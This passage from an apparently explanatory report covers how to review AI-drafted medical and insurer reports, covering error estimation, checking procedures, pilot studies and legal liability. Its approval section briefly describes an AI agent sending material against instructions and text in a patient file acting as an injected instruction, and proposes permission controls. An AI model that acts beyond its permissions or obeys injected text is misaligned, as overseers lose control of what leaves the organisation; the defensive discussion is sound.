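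The solution is to follow the airport's example and seed the error only in a separate copy that the system cannot send. The reviewer works on this copy, while the true draft stays out of reach of any automatic extract. After the test, the reviewer learns about the seeded error and must then review the true draft, because a reviewer who has found the seeded error may assume that the rest is fine. Officers at the airport in the study likewise had to examine the bag again without the projected item.

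An organisation that cannot separate the copies reliably should use reports it has already sent. Reviewers will probably guess that these are tests, so the detection rate will be less realistic, but no partner will receive a seeded error.

### Two reviewers and the errors neither found

Two reviewers working separately can provide an estimate of how many real errors remain in a particular draft, which seeded errors can't do. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and see how many already have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use for faults in software inspections to 1992.

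Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors in a draft, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same.

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 6 | 6 |
| A missed | 4 | Unknown |

B found 6 of A's 12 errors, or half. If B finds half of all errors, then B's 10 must be half of the total:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 are left.

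With such small numbers the simple formula can be inaccurate, and it divides by zero if the reviewers found no errors in common. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, giving 13 × 11 / 7 − 1, or about 19. El Emam and Laitenberger compared six such methods in simulated inspections and found Chapman's the most suitable for two inspectors. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting a range as well. A standard approximation here gives a total of 16 to 25 errors, so up to nine could remain unfound. A one-page report may contain only two or three errors, in which case a useful estimate requires pooling counts from several reports.

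The calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. Shared blind spots violate these assumptions and make the estimate too low. If the draft also contained ten framing errors that neither reviewer would ever notice, the counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 errors left instead of 4.

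Errors that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Reviewers tend to find the same easy errors, so the overlap is large compared with the total. Because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low. In one scenario, El Emam and Laitenberger simulated documents with 30 defects each, 20 of them hard to find. Each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any given easy defect and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. Over 1,000 simulated inspections, the median estimate from the simple formula was 12 defects, which is 60% too low. The estimate can also come out too low if reviewers discuss the draft beforehand.

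The estimate can also be too high. If A concentrates on the numbers and B on the wording, they may find only two of the same errors, and the formula then gives 12 × 10 / 2 = 60 errors. Both reviewers should therefore check everything.

Even a rough estimate of how many defects a draft contains can help someone decide whether it needs another review. El Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a document with 30 defects, of which an inspection finds 20. If the total is estimated at 24, the inspection appears to have found 83% of the defects when it really found 67%. An organisation that requires at least 57% would still be right not to inspect again. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models*, which used real requirements documents from a university course, also found the estimates useful for this decision, although they were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

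Errors that all the reviewers miss can still reverse the decision. If reviewers must find at least 70% of the errors, the draft with 16 found out of an estimated 20 would pass at 80%. But if the ten unnoticed framing errors exist, the reviewers found only 16 of 30, or 53%, and the draft should go back.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (1995) improved its estimates by adjusting them with a factor based on past experience. A hospital could obtain a similar factor by giving its two reviewers practice drafts that each contain 30 known errors. If the capture-recapture formula repeatedly gives an estimate of 20, the hospital should multiply later estimates by about 1.5, at least for drafts with a similar mix of errors.

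## A review procedure from data to release

The procedure has eight steps. Nobody appears to have tested all of them together, and the evidence for individual steps comes almost entirely from documents that each cover one patient. For reports on groups of patients, several steps are supported only by reasoning.

| Step | Who does it | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the data set | Analyst | Outdated or missing data |
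| 2. Calculate figures in code and insert them | Software | Wrong numbers and dates |
| 3. Link every statement to its source | Software | Hallucinations |
| 4. Run automated checks | Software | Slips that a rule can describe, some omissions |
| 5. Check from report to source | Reviewer | False statements |
| 6. Check from source to report | Reviewer | Omissions |
| 7. Ask what the partner would conclude | Second person | Framing errors |
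| 8. Approve one exact version and send it | Approver, then software | Release of the wrong text |

### Fixing the data and the figures

Before the model drafts anything, an analyst saves a read-only copy of the data and notes which patients and dates it covers. Without it, the reviewer may check the draft against different data from what the model received. For example, if 11 late blood results arrive between drafting and review, the number of patients in the diabetes programme with two readings rises from 240 to 251, and the reviewer can't tell whether the draft's 240 is an error. The copy should also include the 160 patients without two readings, with blanks where results are missing. If it included only complete cases, anyone who used the file later wouldn't see those patients.

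Problems with the input can look like errors by the model. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues at Careology asked clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London to rate summaries that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written from patients' entries in Careology's app. Some of the lowest ratings went to summaries that seemed out of date, which the team traced to the lack of a stated time range. Raters also reported dosing errors, but the medication data they expected had never reached the model. A heading that listed the period covered and the sources included would have exposed both problems.

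For a single patient, the main risk is confusing old information with new. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes drafts that attributed earlier test results to the current visit and presented long-standing conditions as new complaints. Giving the model worked examples made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. The study recommends adding timestamps to the input and having a clinician check every claim about timing.

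Next, a program calculates every figure from the saved data. The model never types a number. It writes a placeholder such as MEAN_HBA1C_END, which the software later replaces with 7.9%. A simple check can then reject any digit that the model wrote itself.

This would have prevented the 7.6% in the diabetes draft, but the model could still swap the first and last averages, or describe the 40% as a share of all patients. Long placeholder names such as SHARE_BELOW_7_OF_MEASURED make such mistakes easier to spot. Faulty code will also put the same error in every report, so somebody should first run it on a small table with known answers.

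No experiment seems to have compared inserted figures with figures that a model wrote, but *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* offers a hint. Fifteen surgeons rated summaries for correctness, and 14 of the 17 lowest ratings came from cases that at first looked like errors in dates counted from the operation. Dates may not have been the real cause, but code can easily count days in any case.

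A fixed template alone is not enough. In the Kyoto trial, Takayama and colleagues set the model's randomness to zero and had it extract facts from the record into a template, but the unreviewed drafts still scored lowest.

### Source links

A source link connects a statement in the draft to the passage or table cell that supports it. For example, MedAgentBrief, the drafting system from the Stanford pilot, has the model tag each new statement with the number of the note it came from. A final step turns each tag into a link to the full note (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026, *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*), so the reviewer has to search that note for the supporting line.

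The other method adds links after the summary is written. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe software that converts each sentence of the note and the summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software links each summary sentence to its closest match in the note, and one click opens the note at that line.

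A summary sentence can closely match a line in the source and still be wrong. "Moderate narrowing of the aortic valve" is very similar to "severe narrowing of the aortic valve", so if a summary confused the two, the link would probably still lead to the right line. The software classed any match of 0.70 or above as verified, so a false sentence like this one could well pass. Reviewers will see the error only if they open the link instead of relying on the "verified" label.

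It is unknown whether links help reviewers catch more errors. Small and colleagues worked with the software supplier Epic to add them to the New York University tool only after their editing experiment, and did not measure their effect. In their commentary, Subramanian and Rosner call the links a key feature for busy clinicians, which is a reasonable expectation but not a result. The 46 clinicians who tried the click-to-inspect software gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100, but Parambath and colleagues did not measure how many errors the clinicians found.

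Links may save time. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a pilot in which physicians who relied on linked summaries of heart failure patients often finished chart review tasks faster, with no loss of accuracy. However, they were using the summaries to look things up, not to check a draft before release.

Links can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians who saw no support for the AI in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the AI kept theirs in only 8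 of 23.

Those numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves. Someone who already half believes an answer may judge its sources leniently, so the study can't show that the sources changed the physicians' minds. The result is still a good reason to link to the exact passage and have the reviewer read it. Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers tend to treat the mere presence of a citation as proof.

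### Automated checks

The most dependable checks are simple rules. Software can compare every inserted figure with the table, reject dates outside the reporting period, and flag the word "cut" when the data include no comparison group. Rules can also catch some clinical errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that two of three commercial note-taking products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. A rule that looks for examination findings in telephone notes could flag these errors.

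Other checks use a second model. MedFactEval, from the Stanford team, tests whether a summary includes a few facts that a physician considers essential:

1. A senior physician picks three key facts for the patient, such as a new diagnosis, a change in treatment or an essential follow-up appointment.
2. Ten different models each judge whether the summary includes each fact, and the majority decides.
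3. The models also vote on whether the summary contradicts any of the facts.

Grolleau and colleagues tested the voting on 60 AI summaries of 30 hospital stays, using the majority view of seven physicians as the standard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. On GPT-4o's summaries, the models scored 81%, while a single physician compared with the other six scored 67%. On DeepSeek-R1's summaries, the models scored 75%, about the same as a single physician.

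The method detects an omission only if someone has listed the missing fact, so a summary checked against three facts per patient can pass and still leave out a fourth that matters. In the test, physicians took the facts from an existing human-written summary, which a new patient wouldn't have. In live use, Grolleau and colleagues want the clinician to name the facts for each patient. The diabetes report would need its own list, including the 160 patients without two readings and the lack of a comparison group.

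A reviewer can spot a weak draft with even a short list of key facts. GPT-4o, an older model, included only 48% of the key facts when it wrote a summary in one step, and 65% when it used MedAgentBrief.

Without a list, models are poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that sells evaluation tools, built 500 pairs of notes, each with one intact version and one containing a single error, and tested eight ways of asking a model to score them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the versions apart when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

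The check worked better when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. At those rates, if 20 of 100 reports had an important omission, the check would flag about 7 of them and 5 of the other 80. About 13 of the 88 reports that passed would still have an omission, or 14% compared with 20% before the check. A person therefore still needs to search the reports that pass.

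A useless checker can also get a decent accuracy score. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 openly available models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, which was wrong in one version and right in the other. Each model checked the two notes separately for errors and passed the pair only if it flagged the wrong note and cleared the right one.

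If the two answers are independent of each other, the chance of passing is

share of wrong notes flagged × share of right notes cleared

Flipping a coin for each note would pass 25% of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5). Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than that, and the best reached 28.0%. One small model, Gemma 3-4B, flagged almost every note as wrong, including 94.2% of the notes that were wrong. It cleared only 7.2% of the right ones and passed 4.6% of the pairs.

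The usual F1 score hides this problem. A program that flags every note finds all the errors, and half of its flags are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, even though it passes none of the pairs. Organisations buying an error checker should therefore ask for results on pairs, or test the checker on their own past drafts and the corrected versions.

Other automated checks may do better than those in the study. The models had to judge the medical content from the note alone, whereas a check before release can compare the draft with its source record. The errors were all replaced statements, not omissions. The one proprietary model tested, GPT-5 mini from August 2025, passed 42.3% of the pairs in one of the four test sets, and stronger models have appeared since. Even so, 42.3% is far too low for a checker that decides which reports a person reads.

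A person also needs to interpret scores given by a model. Ahmad and colleagues found that a second model had given their cancer summaries low completeness scores mainly because the summaries did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

### The reviewer's two passes

Before opening the draft, the reviewer writes a short list of what the partner needs to know. This takes a few minutes and makes the reviewer less likely to rely on the draft to judge what is important.

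In the first pass, the reviewer checks each statement in the report against its linked source, comparing the wording, including negatives and expressions of doubt such as "possible". If a statement has no support, the reviewer removes it or finds a source for it. The plan is a good place to start, because Williams and colleagues found many of the hallucinations there. Claims about the order of events also deserve attention, since the senior doctors in the New York study attributed many of the confabulations to awkward language and muddled sequences.

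In the second pass, the reviewer works from the source to the report, using the list. The evidence that the list helps people is indirect. Fox and colleagues found that working from a list helped models, but they also note that physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as other errors. People may need the list less than models do, but it still gives the reviewer something definite to look for.

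Software can suggest items for the list. *OmitEHR* (2026) produced ten possible omissions for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries, and two clinicians judged them separately. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of the suggestions meaningful, and both considered 28.4% meaningful. A reviewer using such a tool would reject many suggestions, but 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one suggested omission that both clinicians confirmed.

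*CARE* (2026) reports another test, in which suggestions raised coverage of omissions from 50.4% to 79.0%. The three clinicians who took part were co-authors. Nobody scored their final edited summaries, so it is unclear how many missing facts they put back correctly.

### A second reader for the conclusion

A second person now reads the finished text without the table and writes down what they would conclude as the partner. They look at the data only after doing this, to check whether the data support that conclusion. They don't recheck the figures, because that would draw them back into comparing statements one by one.

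For the diabetes draft, the second reader might write "the programme prevents one in five admissions". The table has no comparison group, so it can't support that claim, and the sentence goes back to the author.

Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a draft from the Stanford pilot that correctly said a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft left out that the nine-day treatment course was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor could easily have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment.

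No experiment appears to have tested a second reader of this kind. The step takes little effort for a one-page report. The reader doesn't need to be a statistician to write down a conclusion, but judging whether the data support it may require one.

### Approving and sending one version

Approval should apply to one exact file. When the approver signs, software computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's entire contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash. The sending system compares the outgoing file's hash with the approved file's hash and blocks the file if they differ.

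This step is meant to prevent the kind of failure reported in the London case, where the wrong version of a summary went into the record. It also stops late edits and regenerated drafts from going out under an old approval. The approver has to sign the final PDF, including attachments, because converting a document changes its fingerprint. Diagnosis codes sent through an automatic extract need the same protection. The fingerprint confirms that the partner receives the approved text, but not that the text is correct.

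The risk is greater when an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, drafts the report and also has access to email. An instruction to wait for approval is only more text in the model's input, and the model may misread it or fail to follow it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI described a model that had posted to public GitHub, a site for sharing code, against its instructions. A document in the patient's file could also contain text that the model takes as a new instruction.

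If the agent's account has no permission to send, the mail system rejects any attempt, whatever the model writes. The agent can save files to a drafts folder, and a separate program with permission to send releases only those with an approved fingerprint. The agent must not be able to record approvals, and it needs no access to shared folders or websites through which a report could leave. Someone can still set the permissions incorrectly, so the organisation should test them by having the agent try to send a dummy report.

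### The Stanford pilot

The Stanford pilot tried several of these steps, including citations, automated checks and review by the treating physicians, with real patients. It ran from August to October 2025 on a 24-bed unit, and the results appeared in May 2026. Physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

They also gave feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. TechTarget quotes the researchers' description of the omissions, which included discharge plans for stable chronic conditions as well as the missing doubt and emphasis. Physicians saw no potential for harm in 88 of the unedited summaries. They rated one, the antibiotics summary, as likely to cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators decided that it posed no risk. The other 11 had some potential for mild harm. (Stanford University gives 21, probably a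 slip, since the ratings would then add up to 110.)

Physicians had used 88 of the 100 summaries, and only 12 came from the 165 they had not used. If physicians skipped the worst drafts, the error rates for all drafts were higher than these figures. The ratings also cover the drafts before editing, so they don't measure how many errors reached the next doctor.

In the pilot, time per summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five became faster and two slower. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4, and the researchers think the main benefit was less mental effort. But only ten physicians answered both surveys, and there was no comparison group, so the results can't prove that the tool reduced burnout, just as the diabetes programme's results can't prove that it cut admissions.

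### Does the review use up the time saved?

For short documents, editing an AI draft may take longer than writing from scratch. In the Kyoto trial, physicians took roughly seven and a half minutes to write a discharge summary from scratch, and a draft seemed to save only a minute. They took just under three minutes to write a referral letter, and a draft seemed to add almost a minute. If that increase is real, they had little reason to use a draft for these letters, except that the edited versions scored higher.

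A saving of one to three minutes doesn't free enough time for a second reader either. If an organisation introduces a model to save staff time and then reviews every document thoroughly, the saving will probably shrink or disappear.

The objection is weaker for reports that already needed a careful check before anyone used a model. An insurer deciding on a payment needs correct figures whoever wrote the text, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole review to the use of AI. The code that calculates the diabetes figures and the rules that check them can also run again next quarter, but someone still has to read each new draft because it can contain new errors.

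If a thorough review takes longer than writing the report, it makes sense to write it without the model. Cutting the review until the model appears to save time would only shift the work of checking to the partner.

### Matching effort to risk

The full procedure suits reports used to decide someone's care or a payment, such as a discharge summary with changed medicines or the diabetes programme's report to its insurer. For a discharge summary, the treating doctor can make both passes, with a second reader for complicated cases. For routine reports, such as a monthly letter confirming how many appointments took place, software can run steps 1 to 4 on every report while a person reviews a random sample.

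A draft's review category should depend on its possible consequences, not its document type. Even a routine-looking summary of a tonsillitis visit can trigger years of screening invitations if it adds a diagnosis code to the patient's file. It is safer to give full review to any draft that adds a diagnosis, changes a medicine or affects a payment.

Sampling saves a lot of time but stops few errors. Suppose a clinic sends 500 routine letters a month, 10 of them with a serious error, and its reviewers catch a third of such errors. Reviewing every letter for five minutes would take about 42 hours and stop three or four of the ten. Reviewing a random 50 would take about four hours, and the chance of finding even one error would be 28%:

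1 − (1 − 0.02 × 1/3)^50 ≈ 0.28

If the reviewers instead spent 15 minutes on each of the 50 letters and caught 80% of the errors, the review would take 12.5 hours and that chance would rise to about 55%. Reviewers should therefore spend longer on each letter in a small sample than they would if they had to read all 500. Even then, finding no errors in a month is weak evidence that the letters are fine.

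One serious error in the sample is enough reason to stop the batch and check the rest. The clinic should also return to full review for a while whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the template or the data feed, because its earlier samples came from a different system.

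## Who answers for an error that reaches a partner

Suppose an insurer pays the diabetes programme a bonus based on a report that 40% of patients reached their target, then learns that the figure for everyone enrolled is 24%. Asking who is responsible could mean asking whose job it was to catch the error, who now has to explain and correct it, or who, if anyone, has to pay.

Responsibility, in the sense used here, means having a task to do. Accountability is the duty to explain an error, put it right and bear its consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A GP who runs a practice alone and signs a letter has all three. In a larger organisation, they usually fall to different parties. For example, a nurse has the task of comparing the draft with the table, the medical director has to explain the mistake to the insurer, and the programme pays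 because it signed the contract. Under American and English law, employers are also generally liable for harm their employees cause through carelessness at work.

| Party | Task | Accountable for | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Compare the draft with the source record | What they checked and what they let through | Seldom personal for an employee, though a clinician can face a malpractice claim |
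| Approver | Decide whether the report may leave | The decision to release, and knowing what review it rests on | As for the reviewer, and more if they certified the figures personally |
| Organisation | Supply time, data, tools and trained people | The whole report | Usually the first target of a claim |
| Software developer | Build and test the tool, disclose its known limits | Defects, and false claims about the tool | To its customer under contract, and to injured patients in some countries |
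| Partner | Read the report with ordinary care | Its own decisions based on the report | May lose part of its claim, or owe compensation to a patient it harms |

The partner belongs in the table because the partner still decides how to act on the report. If a discharge summary lists penicillin and the family doctor's own file records a penicillin allergy, the doctor shares responsibility with the hospital for dealing with the conflict.

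### Does whoever signs answer for the content?

Many organisations use the simpler rule that whoever signs the report answers for everything in it. The argument for this rule is that by signing, a person assures the partner that the content is correct. Since the signer could have checked the content and was free to refuse to sign, the argument goes, they must answer for it if it turns out to be false.

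The first premise depends on what the signature means. A doctor who signs a discharge summary normally vouches for what it says, but a director's signature on a programme report may mean only that it can go out. A line beside the signature can make clear what the signer is vouching for, for example "I checked the percentages against the data table of 3 July but not the individual blood results".

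The second premise is often false because the signer may have had too little time or no access to the table. Even a careful review misses errors, so a conscientious person can sign an incorrect report.

The third premise holds for accountability but not for blame. A newspaper editor prints a correction to a reporter's story even when the editor wasn't careless, because readers need someone to turn to. In the same way, the director owes the insurer an explanation and correct figures even if no reasonable check would have found the error. The argument therefore shows that a signer should explain errors and see that someone fixes them, but it doesn't establish that the signer is at fault or who should pay.

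*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when people ignore that limit. It compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame even though a control-room light had misled them. The light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, because it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

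A reviewer of AI drafts can easily end up in the same position. The NHS attributed the London case to human error, which leaves out the software that produced the false diagnoses. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a paper by Medical Protection, a British body that defends doctors against claims. Medical Protection warns that clinicians could become the "liability sink" for AI errors, because they may face an allegation of negligence if they reject a correct output and the patient does badly, and are the obvious people to sue if they accept a wrong one. Its concern extends to AI scribes and documentation assistants. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers a brief in JAMA Health Forum with a similar complaint, that doctors bear full accountability for tools whose workings they can't see.

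The usual reply is that nobody checks a report unless a named person answers for it, because everyone assumes that somebody else has opened the table. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) offers some experimental support for this. Volunteers did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed, and those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. However, the task was not document review, and the volunteers could read the other instruments, while a reviewer without the table has no comparable way to check the report.

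So the reply is a good reason to name someone, but responsibility shouldn't end with that person. If a manager allows two minutes per draft, the manager should answer for that limit. A reviewer who has recorded "no access to the table, figures not checked" has done the part of the job that was possible, and whoever releases the report after reading that note takes over the risk.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

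The American Medical Association (AMA), the biggest professional body for US doctors, set out a division along these lines in two documents of October 2026. The first was a non-binding governance framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions, including documentation. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, how much each party answers for under the framework depends on what it had the authority to decide, what it controlled, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented or limited the harm.

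These four criteria fit outcome reports well. The reviewer of the diabetes draft may know the risk but have no authority to stop the report. The director can stop it but may not know that 160 patients are missing. The developer controls how the model drafts but has never seen the insurer's contract. None of them meets all four, so a rule that makes one person answer for every error gives odd results.

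The second document, an issue brief published on 29 October, deals with liability. Muoio (2026) describes it in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* as a more detailed account of how the AMA thinks the parties should share responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI. The brief gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the health organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the development and deployment is outside their control, which is also Elish's objection.

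*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendor indemnification clauses. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, and either the vendor or the customer can make it. The criticism makes most sense for clauses in which the customer promises to cover the vendor. Under such a clause, a hospital could have to pay for a defect in software it did not write and can't inspect.

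On 9 November the AMA's delegates went further and voted to seek laws protecting doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports. They also want the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) adds that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and others to answer for harmful errors by products whose use they require, and AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. An earlier AMA policy that Nashville Medical News quotes had already called for whoever mandates the AI to bear all applicable liability.

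The AMA represents doctors, and its proposals predictably move liability away from them, but others without that interest also favour sharing liability. The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license doctors, had issued principles that the AMA read as making the physician solely liable. Glenn Cohen, a professor of health law at Harvard, told Law360 he was surprised by how much the principles emphasised physicians, and suggested that hospitals that buy or introduce AI badly should bear some of the liability.

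The proposal leaves a large gap for outcome reports because it concerns harm to patients, not losses to an insurer that overpays. The AMA's protection for a doctor who used a tool "as intended" is also limited, because developers of drafting tools usually state that the intended use includes checking the draft.

### Rules for reports on one patient

Few countries have settled these questions in law. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a survey by the World Health Organization's European office, which found that only four countries in the region had liability standards for AI errors in health care. Rules on review are slightly more common, and nearly all concern individual patients.

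Texas comes closest to a direct duty to review. Under Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, health practitioners may use AI for diagnostic purposes only if they review all records created with it, to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell patients about the use of AI. "Diagnostic purposes" includes recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. A tool that adds "likely angina" to a summary plausibly falls under this definition, but one that only arranges a doctor's dictated letter under headings may not.

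California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore encourages review but doesn't require it, and it sets no standard for how thorough the review must be. It covers communications with patients, so it doesn't apply to a letter to a referring doctor or an insurer, but it could well apply to a discharge summary that the patient takes home.

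Legislatures in 30 states passed 115 AI measures in 2026, with human oversight in health care among the most common subjects, according to a count cited in KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026). One of them, in California, requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, conclude that hospitals and clinics, not only developers, will answer for how AI behaves in patient care. That moves some of the responsibility from the person who signs a report to the organisation that sets the conditions for review.

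US federal rules have concentrated on disclosure. One rule, described in an AMA explainer, requires developers of electronic health records to give physicians and other users certain information about the AI in their products. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove the detailed "model card" part of these requirements. A model card lists, for example, the data a model learned from and where it performs badly. Without the requirement, a hospital that wants to warn its reviewers about a tool's known weaknesses would have to get that information through its contract with the vendor.

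The main text in England is NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI note-taking ("ambient scribing"). NHS England expects the user to check and approve the output before anyone acts on it, and warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims that arise from using such products. A hospital therefore can't assume that buying an approved tool passes the risk to the supplier.

An injured English patient would struggle to use product liability law against the developer. That law makes even careful producers pay for harm from defective products. Phillips explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not treat standalone software as a "product", though the position isn't entirely settled and the Law Commission plans a review. The patient would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and caused the harm.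 A new EU directive does include software, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so an insurer that paid too large a bonus could not use it.

### Does the EU AI Act require a review?

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties of human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override them. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) summarises Article 26, under which organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

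A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. A tool that drafts discharge summaries could qualify if its manufacturer intends the output to inform diagnosis or treatment. A system is also high-risk if its use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage and pricing health insurance for individuals.

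A tool that turns a table of 400 patients into prose for an insurer falls under neither path. The insurer's involvement doesn't change this, because the health insurance entry covers assessing individual people, not paying a supplier. The oversight duties therefore probably don't apply to the diabetes report.

The high-risk duties are not yet in force, even for the tools they cover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Until then, a hospital in the EU that reviews AI-drafted summaries does so because of medical law, its own policy or a contract.

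Under Article 50 of the Act, organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A programme that puts its annual results on a public website might have to consider this rule. The rule shouldn't apply to a report the programme sends privately to an insurer, because that report isn't published.

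### When a partner loses money

To get its bonus back over a group report, the insurer would rely mostly on contract law and the law on careless statements, because the rules in the previous two sections don't cover this. These laws are much older and apply in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text.

A warranty is a promise in a contract that something is true. If the programme warrants that "all reported outcome figures are accurate and use the definitions in Schedule 2", and one figure is wrong or uses a different definition, the programme has broken its promise. The insurer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. This warranty is much stronger than a clause promising "human review of all reports", because the programme could keep that promise and still send a wrong figure.

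Negligent misrepresentation is a claim for loss caused by a careless false statement, and it can exist without a contract. The details vary by country and state, but the insurer would generally have to show five things:

- the statement was false or misleading
- the programme did not take reasonable care over it
- the programme knew that the insurer would use it for this kind of decision
- the insurer relied on it, and it was reasonable to do so
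- the insurer lost money as a result

In the leading English case, *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a reference for one of its customers, and an advertising agency relied on it and lost money. The House of Lords accepted that a person can owe a duty of care for such statements, but the agency lost its claim because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A disclaimer can therefore matter a great deal, but a line such as "drafted with AI, may contain errors" would help much less in a report that a contract requires to be accurate, because the contract would normally prevail.

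Accurate statements can also be misrepresentations. In *Dimmock v Hallett* (1866), the seller of an estate correctly described its farms as let to tenants but left out that the tenants had given notice to leave. The court treated this as a misrepresentation. "40% of patients reached target" closely resembles that description because the calculation is right but the missing 160 patients change what it means. A programme therefore can't defend a framing error just by showing that each figure matches the table.

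If the insurer has a contract with the programme, many American courts will expect it to rely on that contract and won't allow a separate negligence claim for purely financial loss. Negligent misrepresentation matters more to partners without a contract, such as a second insurer that joins the programme after reading the report.

An indemnity determines who bears a loss in the end. If the developer has promised to indemnify the programme, the programme pays the insurer first and then asks the developer to reimburse it. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) points out that such a promise doesn't prevent the lawsuit, almost certainly has a cap, and was never signed by the customer who suffered the loss. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* still advises health organisations to bargain for an indemnity, adequate insurance for the developer,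 and an agreement that the disclaimers in the developer's terms of service won't apply. The insurance matters because an indemnity from a start-up with no insurance and six months' cash is worth very little.

If the partner is Medicare, as in ACCESS, the government has a further remedy under the US False Claims Act. It can recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly uses a false record to get paid. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for whether the information is true. An honest mistake after a proper check does not violate the Act, but a director who certifies payment figures that nobody has compared with the data has a much weaker defense.

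### Court cases so far

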